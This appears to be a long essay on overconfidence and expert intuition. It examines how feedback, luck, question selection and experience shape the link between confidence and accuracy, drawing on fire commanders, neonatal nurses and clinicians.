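Experience could correct all this if outcomes showed people which judgments had been wrong. But people usually judge in order to decide something, and the decision affects which outcomes they see. In 1978 Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth modelled mathematically how confidence can grow under these circumstances. They summarise the result in *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981): under a wide range of conditions, people can learn to be overconfident in poor judgment and stay that way.

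Suppose a manager hires 20 of 100 applicants but cannot tell good ones from bad. Sixty per cent of applicants would do the job adequately, so on average 12 of her 20 would. Training raises that to 16.

| | 20 hired | 80 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Would do adequately without training | 12 | 48 |
| Do adequately after training | 16 | nobody finds out |

The manager sees 16 successes in 20 and concludes that she is a good judge of people. She never sees how the 80 applicants she turned away would have done, and 48 of them would have done adequately even without the training. If she had chosen 20 applicants at random, she could have expected the same 16 successes.

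Her results would look much the same if her judgment were better or worse. Training that raises the success rate from 60% to 80% prevents half of the failures. Suppose it does the same for any group. A manager with excellent judgment, who picks 20 employees of whom 80% would succeed without training, ends up with 18 successes (16 plus half of the other four). A manager whose picks are worse than random, and would succeed only half the time without training, still gets 15. The difference is three employees in 20, while luck alone typically moves the unskilled manager's total by nearly two in either direction.

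A manager with some skill will also have a higher success rate when she takes only the 20 most promising applicants than when she has to take 80, although her judgment is the same. She may therefore mistake the effect of having many applicants and few vacancies for greater skill.

The manager doesn't wonder about the people she rejected because, as Einhorn and Hogarth point out, people tend to neglect things that did not happen and seldom look for evidence against what they believe. Sixteen good employees are easy to remember, but to work out whether she chose well, she would need to compare them with people who never worked for her. She could hire and train a few rejected applicants at random, but if her judgment is good, the company would end up with some bad employees. Similarly, when a human supervisor takes control from a robot, nobody sees what the robot would have done.

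Sometimes a prediction causes the outcome that seems to confirm it. Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well and gives them better service. Suppose he picks 40 of 100 customers at random, and good service raises the chance of a generous tip from 30% to 50%. He will get generous tips from about 20 of the 40 he favoured and 18 of the 60 he didn't. His predictions appear to separate good tippers from bad ones. If he had written down how confident he was that each customer would tip well, he would even appear to have resolution, since those he felt surest about did tip generously more often. To test whether he can predict tips, he would have to give good service to some customers he expected to tip badly and poor service to some he expected to tip well, and risk losing money.

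The most troubling case is a story Hogarth took from the American physician and essayist Lewis Thomas, about a doctor who spread typhoid with his unwashed hands. Whenever the doctor suspected a patient was about to fall ill, he checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and so infected many of the people he had picked out.

The hiring manager would learn a lot if she could see what became of everyone she rejected. Complete records would have misled the physician further, because the patients he left alone would have stayed healthy more often than those he examined, strengthening his belief in his gift for diagnosis. His feedback was also fairly prompt and perfectly clear, since a patient either developed typhoid or didn't. He could have discovered his mistake only by acting differently, for instance by washing his hands or examining some patients he didn't suspect of having typhoid.

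### Winning streaks

Luck can give people flattering feedback even when they have no influence on the outcome. Decision theorists advise people to judge a decision by how they made it, because the result also depends on things they could not control. Einhorn and Hogarth think this advice goes against a lifetime of learning from results, which are easier to see than the quality of a decision process. Kahneman and Klein mention business books that celebrate leaders who trusted their gut, and suggest that many of their successes owed more to luck than to genius.

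Suppose 200 executives each make five major decisions, and every decision has an even chance of succeeding no matter who makes it. About six executives (200/32) will succeed all five times. They will have had the same feedback as a brilliant strategist, and journalists will want to interview them. Streaks also occur within a single career, as when an investor has a run of good years. Someone who guesses the results of 100 coin tosses has about an 80% chance of getting at least five in a row right.

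A streak is some evidence of skill, but how much confidence it justifies depends on how common skill is. Suppose one manager in ten makes the right call 60% of the time, and the other nine guess and are right half the time. A skilled manager is about 2.8 times as likely as a guesser to be right exactly eight times out of ten. But guessers outnumber skilled managers nine to one, so a manager with that record has only about a 23% chance of being skilled.

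Griffin and Tversky's experiments suggest that most people would put it much higher. Griffin and Tversky told some students that only one in ten coins of a certain kind favoured heads, while the rest favoured tails equally strongly. After eight heads in ten spins, the probability that the coin favoured heads was 55%, but the students' median answer was 80%. They took some account of how rare such coins were, but far too little. Someone judging her own streak probably finds this even harder, because she can remember good reasons for each of her decisions.

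### Are the questions to blame?

Some psychologists think researchers have created part of the overconfidence they report. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting argued in 1991 that people's confidence often reflects real knowledge of their environment, and that it looks excessive because of the questions experimenters choose.

Suppose someone doesn't know which of two cities is larger, but notices that only one has a football team in the top league. If she has learned that such a city is the larger one 80% of the time, she will choose it and say she is 80% sure. Over a random sample of city pairs, she will be perfectly calibrated. But quiz writers like surprising questions. If the smaller city has the team in half the pairs on the test, she will be 80% confident and 50% correct. A test full of obvious pairs would make her look underconfident instead. The theory therefore predicts that overconfidence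 can appear, disappear or reverse depending on which questions are chosen. The Swedish psychologist Peter Juslin also attributed much of the overconfidence to how experimenters selected questions.

Juslin later suggested that small samples could have a similar effect, even if people summarise their experience honestly. Suppose a builder remembers four kitchen renovations, which took between five and nine weeks, and feels sure the next will too. If nothing about the work has changed, the chance that a new case falls within the range of n earlier ones is (n − 1)/(n + 1). For four kitchens that is only 60%. He would need 19 kitchens to be 90% sure. The builder is overconfident even though he remembers every job correctly, because a few cases rarely include the extremes.

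The difficulty of a task also affects whether people overestimate their performance. In Prims and Moore's first study, some participants scored a point only if they guessed a stranger's weight to within 3 pounds. They overestimated their scores by an average of 1.3 points out of ten. Others had to come within 40 pounds, and they underestimated their scores by 1.9. The hard version alone would have suggested that people overrate themselves. Prims and Moore explain that people know their own performance imperfectly, and someone who has done very badly has more room to guess too high than too low.

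These explanations don't account for everything. Harvey (1997) reviewed a proposal that overconfidence is a by-product of randomness in judgment, and objected that its supporters seemed to be using "overconfidence" to mean something different from what psychologists had set out to explain. Moore and Healy (2008), in *Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguish excessive certainty about one's beliefs from overrating one's performance or one's rank among others, and find that excessive certainty is more persistent than the other two.

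Tversky and Griffin tried to avoid trick questions by asking 111 students about 12 events in the coming two weeks, such as whether a football team would win or tie its next two games. Average confidence was 77%, and accuracy was 62%. This evidence is weaker than one might expect from 111 students, because there were only 12 outcomes, and one or two upsets could have lowered everybody's score. The researchers also chose the events instead of drawing them at random.

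Oskamp's experiment is harder for the sampling account to explain. His questions may well have been unusually difficult, or his patient unusual, and either could explain why the judges were overconfident. But the questions and the patient stayed the same throughout, so neither can explain why confidence rose by 20 percentage points while accuracy rose by two.

Both sides of the dispute agree that people who are too confident in their individual answers often give a much more realistic estimate of how many they got right overall. Gigerenzer and his colleagues predicted this difference from their theory, and Tversky and Griffin also report it. Similarly, Kahneman and the other assessors of officer candidates accepted that their forecasts were poor but still felt sure of each one.

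Under the sampling account, too, confidence can fail to identify mistakes. The woman who relies on football teams is 80% sure both when the cue is right and when it misleads her, so, like the invented physician Ames, she can be perfectly calibrated and have no resolution. Unless someone tells her that a quiz contains more surprises than usual, she has no reason to feel less sure.

The accounts make different predictions about professionals. If unrepresentative questions cause most overconfidence, experts should be fairly well calibrated on the ordinary cases they learned from, provided they saw a fair sample of the outcomes. If coherence is the main cause, experts should be overconfident on these cases too, especially the ones that make a good story. To test this, researchers would need to take an unselected run of an expert's own cases and record her confidence in each before the outcome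 is known.

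## What do fire commanders and neonatal nurses show?

The best-known evidence for expert intuition comes from interviews in which fire commanders and nurses described memorable incidents whose outcomes they already knew. Such interviews can reveal which cues experts use, but they are much less useful for finding out how often experts are right, or whether they are more confident when they are right.

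### How fire commanders decide

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco's *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988) gives the full account of a study they first presented in 1986. They interviewed 26 officers from fire departments in Ohio and Indianapolis, who averaged 23 years of firefighting experience and all had at least 12. Each officer described an incident, usually from the past year, that had tested his command or was unusual. The interviewers let him tell the whole story, then went back over it in order, asking what he had seen at each point, what he wanted to achieve and what else he could have done. The technique became known as the critical decision method. Researchers have since used it in fields including health care, the military and emergency response, according to Klein's page *Critical Decision Method*.

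The officers described 32 incidents: 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak. The researchers found 156 decision points, moments when the officer could have done something else. They had expected commanders who were short of time to compare only two options, but even that was rare. The table lists separately a fire at an oil pumping station that was unlike anything the local officers had dealt with.

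| How the officer reached the decision | Pumping station | All other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a typical situation | 10 | 114 |
| Remembered one particular earlier case | 0 | 3 |
| Worked out a new option | 4 | 7 |
| Compared options | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 22 | 134 |

The officers relied on recognition or memory at 127 decision points (81%) and compared options at 18 (under 12%). By their own estimates, they made more than three quarters of the decisions within a minute.

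These shares depend on what counts as a decision. The officers rarely felt they were choosing anything, so the researchers looked for alternatives themselves, and sometimes suggested one that only a foolish novice would consider. The officers had more than one option in mind at only 28 of the 156 decision points, and they compared options at 16 or 18 of those 28 (the report gives both counts). Still, the researchers' methods did not favor finding recognition. They picked difficult incidents and asked about deliberate reasoning first.

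### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein and colleagues used these interviews to build the recognition-primed decision model. In this model, a commander first recognises a situation as typical of a kind he knows. Hundreds of house fires have merged in his memory into a general picture, or prototype, so he doesn't usually recall a single earlier fire. The prototype gives him expectations about what will happen next and an action that normally works. He imagines carrying out that action in the current situation and goes ahead if he sees no problem. Otherwise he adjusts the action, or drops it and considers the next one that comes to mind. He never compares two actions side by side, and he nearly always has something he could do at once.

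In one rescue, a commander went through all these steps in less than a minute. A semi-conscious woman who had jumped from a highway overpass was dangling from the metal supports of a sign, with two firefighters holding on to her. The commander first thought of the standard rescue harness, which fastens from the front. But the woman was face down, and when he imagined turning her over, he realised this would endanger her and his crew. Fastening the harness from behind would strain her back. He rejected the harness and considered a rescue strap, which had the same drawbacks. Then he thought of a ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder. It has a single buckle and goes on easily from behind, so he ordered his crew to use it.

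The woman slipped through the belt because ladder belts fit sturdy firefighters in heavy coats, and she was slender and limp. She fell into the arms of another crew, who had raised a ladder from the road below. The commander realised only afterwards that he could have secured her with a rope.

The commander found the faults in his first two ideas by mentally simulating them, but he missed the fault in the third because he hadn't imagined how loosely the belt would fit. The model describes how he could choose a plan so quickly, but a plan chosen this way may still fail. The rescue ended well thanks to the other crew, so anyone who judged his decision by its outcome would have called it a success.

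### The floor collapse

Another case in the report became a standard illustration of intuition. An officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on flames towards the back. The fire didn't react as it should have, so he tried again. The room was becoming very hot and strangely quiet. He didn't know what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed within about a minute. The main fire had been in the basement, where he hadn't expected it.

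The officer put his decision down to a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues suggest that he had noticed a mismatch. He had recognised an ordinary house fire, in which water cools the room and great heat comes with noise. But this fire was under the floor, so the water was missing it and the room could be hot and quiet at once. Only three of the 156 decision points depended on a mismatch of this kind. Klein counts noticing such anomalies as part of expertise, and the officer's decision is his most persuasive example. The officer left because he realised that he no longer understood the fire, even though he had not predicted that the floor would collapse.

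The details of this famous story are not certain. The officer was recalling a fire from ten years earlier, and the report contains two versions of it. In the main text, the floor falls after the crew has left. In the appendix, the officer is a captain and is still inside when the floor of the next room gives way. He has stayed because his men think one of the crew is missing, and he escapes by jumping out of a window. In Fire Engineering's *Training Incident Commanders for Decision Making*, he is a lieutenant, and the whole crew has been outside for a minute when the floor collapses.

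All three versions include the heat, the quiet and the order to leave. But by the time of the interview, the officer had known for years that the fire was in the basement, so he also knew which of his impressions had mattered. He may have noticed other odd things that night and forgotten them because they proved irrelevant.

### Nurses who noticed infection early

Crandall and Getchell-Reiter used the critical decision method with nurses in neonatal intensive care, who look after premature or seriously ill newborns. Some of the nurses could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. The 1993 study covered 22 nurses with an average of 13 years' experience, according to *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues*.

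At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. When interviewers asked about particular babies, the nurses described many cues, including poor muscle tone, swelling and what they called "sick eyes". *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* (2019) reports that 36% of the cues behind their correct diagnoses appeared in neither the medical literature nor training materials. Kahneman and Klein note that a few of the cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The nurses can't simply have carried those over from adult medicine.

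Crandall and a colleague, Gamblian, then confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and wrote a training guide for newcomers. The nurses' agreement makes it less likely that the cues were a mistaken belief particular to one ward. But nurses at two hospitals can share a mistaken belief, and comparing the cues with later blood tests would have provided stronger evidence.

In *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, Militello (1995) studied a different disease, necrotizing enterocolitis, in which part of a baby's bowel dies. It kills 20 to 40% of the babies who get it. She interviewed 14 highly experienced nurses and five less experienced ones at three hospitals. The nurses' concern grew in stages. When they saw one or two early signs, such as a swelling belly, they watched the baby more closely. If signs of infection also appeared, they usually called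 a doctor or senior nurse. If they saw a late sign, such as a discoloured abdomen, they called a doctor at once.

To Militello's surprise, the two groups described much the same strategies. She suggests that two years on the job may be enough to learn them. Another possibility is that both groups knew what to look for but the experienced nurses were better at seeing it. Interviews would not reveal that difference.

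### What the interviews leave out

Militello asked each nurse first for a case in which she had correctly suspected the disease, then for a false alarm and a case she had missed. This is better than collecting only successes, but one example of each doesn't show how often each happens. The frequency matters because nearly all babies in intensive care show some of the early signs at some point, but only about 1 to 8% of those admitted develop the disease.

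Suppose 40 of 1,000 babies develop the condition, and two nurses each suspect it early in 32 of the 40. One nurse also suspects it in 96 of the other 960 babies, and the other nurse in 480.

| | First nurse | Second nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Correct suspicions | 32 | 32 |
| False alarms | 96 | 480 |
| Share of suspicions that are correct | 25% | 6% |

Both nurses could tell an interviewer about 32 impressive catches, and both could describe a false alarm if asked. A doctor should take the first nurse's suspicions far more seriously, but only a full count of each nurse's catches and false alarms would show this.

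Firefighters face the same problem when a roof may be about to give way. Such a roof feels spongy, but Klein and colleagues note that any roof can feel spongy to someone inexperienced. A novice who reported every roof as dangerous would never miss a bad one. Part of the expert's skill is not raising the alarm on a sound roof, but people don't tell stories about those cases.

Another difficulty is that nurse managers nominated Militello's experienced group. Colleagues often have good grounds for such opinions, as when firefighters agree that a fire would have spread less under a different captain, but they may also be impressed by someone who always sounds sure. A study that selects confident people is poorly suited to testing whether confidence is justified.

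Klein and colleagues acknowledged that they were studying how commanders decided, not whether they decided correctly, and they offered their interviews as a source of hypotheses rather than firm proof of the model. Their interview guide included a question about how confident the officer had been in his information, but they didn't compare the answers with accuracy. Militello sorted the nurses' concern into four levels but didn't report how often each level preceded the disease. The interviews therefore give reasonable support to the claim that these experts have skill, especially where nurses found signs that textbooks had left out, but almost no support to the claim that the experts' confidence tracks their skill.

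### Measuring firefighters' confidence

A few researchers have tested firefighters' confidence directly. *I always know what's going on* (Edgar, Catherwood and colleagues, 2012) begins with a 1994 wildfire that killed 14 firefighters on Storm King Mountain in Colorado. The man in charge had not asked for a weather report that would have warned him of the coming change. He could have asked at any time, but apparently didn't realise he was missing anything.

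Edgar and colleagues showed 20 British firefighters videos and photographs of a house fire and a factory fire. They paused at intervals to present statements about the scene, half of them false. The firefighters marked each statement true or false and rated their confidence from 1 (a guess) to 4 (certain). Their average confidence did not correlate significantly with their accuracy for either the factory fire (0.08) or the house fire (−0.25). But firefighters who were confident about one fire tended to be confident about the other (a correlation of 0.63). The researchers suggest that each person may have a resting level of confidence that stays the same until something such as feedback changes it.

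Sallis, Catherwood and colleagues (2022), in *Situation Awareness and Habitual or Resting Bias*, tested more senior people under more pressure. Their 19 incident commanders had an average of 24 years' experience and took part in two realistic exercises about a year apart. A poor assessment by their peers could cost them part of their salary. In the first exercise, each commander managed a simulated school fire from a fully staffed command vehicle, then judged 24 statements about it. The commanders generally understood the situation and were confident that they did. But again, confidence and accuracy were not significantly correlated in either exercise.

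These results are a reason to be wary of trusting the most confident officer, but they don't settle whether firefighters know their limits. With 20 people, the factory result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5. Accuracy in the house fire was also almost unrelated to accuracy in the factory fire (a correlation of 0.05). If the test doesn't measure a stable ability, confidence is unlikely to predict accuracy on it.

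The correlations also compare people with one another, using each person's average confidence. A firefighter could have been surer of every right answer than of any wrong one, like the invented physician Boyd, and this wouldn't show in the averages. The researchers had a confidence rating for every answer, so they could have tested for resolution. Calibration would be harder to assess, because a 2 or a 3 on a scale from "guess" to "certain" doesn't correspond to a specific percentage.

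Researchers can count misses and false alarms in the exercises, which they could not do in the interviews. Sallis and colleagues found that some commanders tended to reject true information and others to accept false information, and that these leanings carried over to some extent from one exercise to the next (a correlation of 0.34). They also cite an earlier study in which only six of 50 firefighters leaned neither way. Someone who knew a commander's leaning could allow for it, even if the commander was unaware of it.

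### Fires outside the commanders' experience

The pumping station fire in Klein's study began when a huge oil tank ruptured in midwinter and the oil ignited, sending up a wall of flame more than 50 feet high. The site had no water, very little foam and few roads for fire engines. Companies from six small towns had to work together in a wind chill of −40°F, and the masks they wore against the cold made it hard to tell who was in command.

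The chiefs were experienced firefighters, but they had no prototype for a fire like this, which took a week to contain. "Our heads were like stone," one of them said. They compared options at eight of 22 decision points, compared with ten of 134 in all the other incidents. Nine of their decisions took more than five minutes, and no decision in the other incidents took that long. After two days without progress, they spent the third just planning. They eventually brought in consultants who had fought fires of this size and immediately saw what to do. The situation therefore contained usable cues, but the chiefs hadn't had the opportunity to learn them.

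The chiefs could at least tell that the situation was beyond their expertise, which gave them a reason to stop and plan. In Kahneman and Klein's example of a burning skyscraper, the damage to the heat shielding is hidden from view, so a commander might not have that reason.

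## Does a clinician's confidence track being right?

Studies of clinicians often count wrong judgments as well as right ones, which the interviews with fire commanders and nurses could not do. The oldest measured how well clinicians predict what will happen to a patient. More recent ones also asked clinicians how sure they were of a diagnosis.

### Clinicians against formulas

Meehl's 1954 review compared how well clinicians and formulas predicted outcomes such as academic success, reoffending and violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every comparison, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had. Meehl thought this was partly because clinicians absorbed in a particular patient forgot how common the outcome was among patients in general. He later wrote an article about why he disliked case conferences, where his colleagues relied on intuition and ignored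 elementary statistics.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested whether clinicians could beat formulas that imitated them. In data that Meehl had collected, 29 clinical psychologists rated 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. The psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed each patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Goldberg modelled each psychologist's ratings as a weighted sum of the 11 scores, without using the diagnoses.

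The models agreed with the hospitals better than 25 of the 29 psychologists did, usually by a small margin. The last column below converts the correlations into the chance that a psychotic patient would get a higher rating than a neurotic one, assuming the ratings in each group roughly follow a bell curve.

| Source of the ratings | Correlation with the hospitals' diagnosis | Psychotic patient gets the higher rating |
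|---|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 | 66% |
| Model of the typical psychologist | 0.31 | 68% |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 | 70% |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 | 73% |
| Formula adding three scales and subtracting two | 0.44 | 76% |

Like other models of judges, these benefited from being consistent. Goldberg blamed boredom, fatigue and distraction for the random variation in the psychologists' ratings. Averaging the 29 psychologists' ratings also removes much of that variation, and it helped more than modelling them did. The models' advantage was fairly robust, as they still outperformed the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons when Goldberg built them from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest.

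The test was somewhat unfair to the psychologists, who would normally talk to a patient. Also, the "right" answers were other clinicians' diagnoses, some of which may have been wrong.

A team led by William Grove later collected 136 comparisons of clinicians and formulas, mostly from psychology and medicine. Kahneman and Klein report that formulas did better in 63 of them and clinicians in eight, with no difference in the other 65. Some of the formulas' largest advantages were in predicting college grades, suicide attempts, job turnover, juvenile delinquency and the length of psychiatric hospital stays. These outcomes depend partly on later events that neither clinicians nor formulas can foresee. The formulas' advantage in such cases fits Kahneman and Klein's advice to use formulas where cues are weak. They point out that no study showed clinicians missing a strong cue that the formula used.

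But throat infections and gastrointestinal disorders are on the same list of large advantages, even though Kahneman and Klein describe medicine as a fairly high-validity environment. Their view that expertise is fractionated suggests that they should classify each diagnosis separately instead of giving medicine a single label.

These contests compared accuracy, but a clinician's confidence could help even a hospital that has a more accurate formula. Suppose the formula gets 70 of 100 patients right and a clinician gets 65. But on the 20 patients she is surest about, she gets 18 right and the formula gets 15. If the hospital follows her on those 20 and the formula on the other 80, it gets 73 right, more than either alone. This works only if the clinician is especially accurate when she feels sure.

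### Easy cases and hard ones

In 2013 Ashley Meyer and colleagues gave 118 physicians four written cases, two easier and two harder. The physicians diagnosed each one and rated their confidence. HealthDay's *Docs' confidence in diagnosis unrelated to diagnostic accuracy* (2013) reports that confidence and accuracy were not associated. According to Isabel Healthcare's *Patients' Diagnostic Accuracy is Better than Physicians!* (2013), the physicians got 55% of the easier cases right but only 6% of the harder ones. Yet their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of ten.

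More confident physicians asked for fewer additional tests. CRICO's *Bold and Wrong* adds that physicians generally didn't seek more tests or consultations for harder cases, although they did ask for more reference material. So their confidence may have made them less likely to order a test that could have exposed a mistake.

Two experiments with less experienced people found a similar pattern. *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (Staal, Katarya and colleagues, 2023) used chest X-rays, and *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* (Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues, 2019) used photographs of skin conditions. The table shows confidence as a percentage of the top rating.

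| Participants | Easier cases: right | Easier cases: confidence | Harder cases: right | Harder cases: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 physicians | 55% | 72% | 6% | 64% |
| 116 Dutch interns | 65% | 63% | 40% | 54% |
| 61 Brazilian final-year students | 69% | 68% | 20% | 56% |

The size of the overconfidence on hard cases means little by itself. A rating of 6 out of 10 may not mean a 60% chance of being right, and hard cases can make people look overconfident, as surprising quiz questions do. Costa Filho and colleagues defined the "difficult" images as the six that their students diagnosed worst, so the students were bound to look overconfident on those six unless they knew exactly which images they were failing on.

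From easier to harder cases, the physicians' accuracy fell by 49 percentage points and their confidence by 8. The interns' accuracy fell by 25 points and their confidence by 9, and the students' by 49 and 12. Confidence fell in all three groups, but much less than accuracy did. A case may be hard because it looks like something familiar, and then a doctor has no reason to feel much less sure than usual.

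### Telling right diagnoses from wrong ones

A small drop in average confidence could still be useful if it were consistent, as it was for the invented physician Boyd. To find out whether it is consistent, researchers need to measure resolution by comparing each person's confidence in her right answers with her confidence in her wrong ones.

In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021) asked 117 doctors training to specialise in internal medicine to diagnose eight written cases each. The doctors then reread the patients' histories and rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 100%. On average, they were 12 percentage points more confident in their right diagnoses than in their wrong ones. But a doctor's average confidence accounted for only 3% of the variation in accuracy between doctors.

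A supervisor could therefore learn something by asking a resident which of her diagnoses she doubts most, but almost nothing from knowing which resident is most confident. The second result is less certain, though. With only eight cases, luck alone would typically move the score of a resident who is right half the time by about 18 percentage points, which makes any link between confidence and accuracy harder to detect.

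The residents were also faster when they were right, averaging 115 seconds against 129 when they were wrong, so a quick answer was not a warning sign. But their doubts did little to guide when they wanted to look something up. They wanted to do so for 68% of their wrong diagnoses and 59% of their right ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

Staal and colleagues also tried to induce mistakes by first showing residents a similar patient with a different disease. This rarely worked, but the 28 residents who gave the earlier patient's diagnosis took 115 seconds, the same as for right answers. Their average confidence was 54%, between the 63% for right answers and the 47% for other mistakes. The sample is too small to settle anything, but the results fit Kahneman and Klein's warning that a false recognition can feel much like a true one.

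Specialists' confidence can also be informative. Cartocci, Luschi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience in Facial Melanoma*, asked 157 dermatologists and dermatology residents to judge magnified images of dark facial patches that pathologists had already diagnosed. The participants correctly judged whether a patch was melanoma 78% of the time when they felt confident, 66% when they were uncertain and 61% when they were not confident. About 58% of the patches in the image collection were not melanoma, so someone who answered "not melanoma" every time would have been right almost as often as the participants were when they lacked confidence.

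*Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* (Ali, Zahra and colleagues, 2025) also found that confidence predicted accuracy. The 252 participants were given seven cases, each with five possible diagnoses. The odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of about 1.27 with each extra point of confidence on a ten-point scale. If answers rated 4 were right 50% of the time, answers rated 9 would be right about 76% of the time.

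One of the seven cases, a patient with facial palsy, was an exception. The condition paralyses half the face, and the healthy side pulls the mouth towards it, so a casual observer can mistake the healthy side for the affected one. Only 35% of participants gave the right answer, and some of the others recognised the palsy but chose the wrong side. Yet participants' average confidence was 6.3 out of ten, higher than for herpes zoster, which 54% got right. A misleading cue can lead people to a wrong answer without making them doubt it, even when their confidence is informative in other cases.

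### Experience

In *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure*, Yang, Thompson and Bland (2012) compared 34 experienced nurses with 63 nursing students. Each person worked through 25 scenarios based on real emergency patients, in a mock hospital room with a computerised mannequin. For each scenario, they judged whether the patient was at risk of a critical event, such as death, resuscitation or admission to intensive care, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

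| | Experienced nurses | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73.5% | 73.7% |
| Average confidence | 80% | 73% |
| Resolution, as a share of its maximum | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The nurses averaged 12 years of experience and were more confident than the students, but they were no more accurate and no better at telling their right judgments from their wrong ones. Chance also inflates both resolution scores. A nurse whose confidence had nothing to do with whether she was right would still score about 0.17 on average if she spread her 25 ratings over five levels, because her accuracy would differ somewhat between levels by luck.

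The experiment gave experienced nurses little chance to use what they knew. The mannequin and its monitor supplied five pieces of information: blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and level of consciousness. A mannequin doesn't have the "sick eyes" that alerted the neonatal nurses. In eight of the 25 scenarios, a standard warning score based on these five signs also didn't match what happened to the patient, so the more closely a nurse followed the usual signs, the more of these scenarios she would get wrong. Yang and colleagues classed the eight as difficult and found, as one would expect, that nurses were overconfident on them.

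Participants had only 20 seconds to judge about half of the scenarios, and here too the time pressure didn't hurt their accuracy. It made them more confident about the easy scenarios and less confident about the difficult ones, which is a change in the right direction.

Cartocci and colleagues also found that confidence rose with experience. Doctors with less than a year's practice in reading such images felt confident about 28% of their judgments, while those with more than eight years felt confident about 64.5%. But accuracy hardly changed. When choosing among six diagnoses, the beginners were right 48% of the time and the veterans 49%.

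The veterans' greater confidence may mean that they had learned which patches they could judge, without learning to judge more of them correctly. In every experience group, confident judgments about melanoma were right between 76% and 80% of the time. The veterans were right 71% of the time overall, so their less confident judgments must have been right only about 55% to 62% of the time. If the beginners were also right about 71% of the time overall, their less confident judgments were right about 68% of the time, and the veterans' confidence separated good judgments from bad ones more sharply than the beginners' did. The study compared different people at one time, however, so it can't show that any individual improved in this way.

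### Practice with immediate feedback

Better feedback should improve both accuracy and confidence, and Staal and colleagues tested this in their X-ray experiment. The 116 interns who finished it were about 23 years old and had little clinical experience. They first diagnosed 20 chest X-rays, choosing from fluid around the lung, air around the lung, collapsed lung tissue, a tumour or no abnormality. CT scans had confirmed the correct diagnoses. After each diagnosis, all the interns saw the image again. One randomly assigned group received no further information, another learned whether they had been right, and a third got the correct diagnosis with an explanation of how to recognise it. All three groups then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback.

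| Result on the ten new X-rays | No feedback | Told right or wrong | Given an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 49% | 65% | 68% |
| Average confidence | 57% | 64% | 64% |
| Variation in interns' accuracy that confidence accounts for | 5% | 12% | 19% |

Twenty cases with immediate feedback greatly improved the interns' accuracy. This is good evidence that rapid, clear feedback helps people learn when there are valid cues to learn from. Hearing only "right" or "wrong" helped about as much as an explanation, although outcome feedback alone had not helped people in the laboratory tasks that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed. The interns may have learned from it more easily because every X-ray had one definite answer, confirmed by CT, and they could look at the image again after finding out whether they were right.

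The evidence about confidence is weaker. Staal and colleagues conclude that feedback improved calibration, but their measure (the last row of the table) shows whether the more confident interns were also more accurate, which is neither calibration nor resolution. The increase from 5% to 19% may also be due to chance. By a standard test, a difference at least this large would occur more than a quarter of the time if feedback had no effect, assuming confidence and accuracy were positively related in all three groups.

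The first two rows show better calibration in the ordinary sense. Interns without feedback were overconfident by about eight points, and neither feedback group had this gap, because accuracy rose by 16 to 19 points while confidence rose by only six or seven. Staal and colleagues acknowledge that the interns may have become better at reading X-rays without becoming better at judging how sure to be.

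The benefit also appeared only on easy X-rays, which all three experts who checked the images had diagnosed correctly. On these, confidence accounted for 6% of the variation in accuracy among interns who got no feedback and 22% among those who got explanations. On difficult X-rays, which only two of the three experts had diagnosed correctly, it accounted for 1% or 2% in every group. But only two of the ten test images were difficult, so an intern could score only 0%, 50% or 100% on them. With so few possible scores, confidence could hardly have predicted accuracy well even if the interns had known their limits.

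Earlier experiments that Staal and colleagues cite make the result more credible. In one, right-or-wrong feedback improved calibration on easy clinical cases. In another, it didn't help on difficult cases, and participants became underconfident. Feedback may help less on hard cases because a learner who can't see what made a case deceptive may learn only that she was wrong.

### A second look

If a wrong first impression feels right, a doctor might do better to question every first impression, even those she feels sure about. Costa Filho and colleagues gave their 61 students 30 seconds to diagnose each of 12 skin conditions from a photograph alone. This task is about as close to pure recognition as any in these experiments. One group then spent three and a half minutes listing the features for and against their diagnosis, and did the same for two alternatives. The other group looked for medical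 terms in a word puzzle. Everyone then gave a final diagnosis and rated their confidence in it.

The students who reflected went from 46% right beforehand to 50% afterward, while the puzzle group went from 40% to 38%. Reflection therefore probably added about six percentage points, or less than one extra correct image in 12.

The researchers had expected students who looked for evidence against their own diagnoses to become less overconfident, but they found no clear effect on confidence or calibration. On the difficult images, the students who had looked for such evidence were right 23% of the time, but their average confidence was 59%. At the end, the students estimated how many images they had diagnosed correctly, and these estimates did not correlate significantly with their actual scores in either group.

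Reflection therefore seems to help a little with finding the right answer, but not with knowing whether an answer is right. A student who doesn't know which features distinguish two skin diseases can't list them, however long she looks. More experienced doctors might benefit more, since they have more knowledge to check their first impression against.

### What clinicians find out at work

An anaesthetist who gives too much of a drug may see the patient's blood pressure fall within minutes, and can connect the fall to the dose. An emergency physician who sends a patient home may never learn that another hospital found a tumour six months later. Staal and colleagues write that individual clinicians rarely get feedback on their diagnoses, especially the wrong ones, and often take silence as a sign that they were right.

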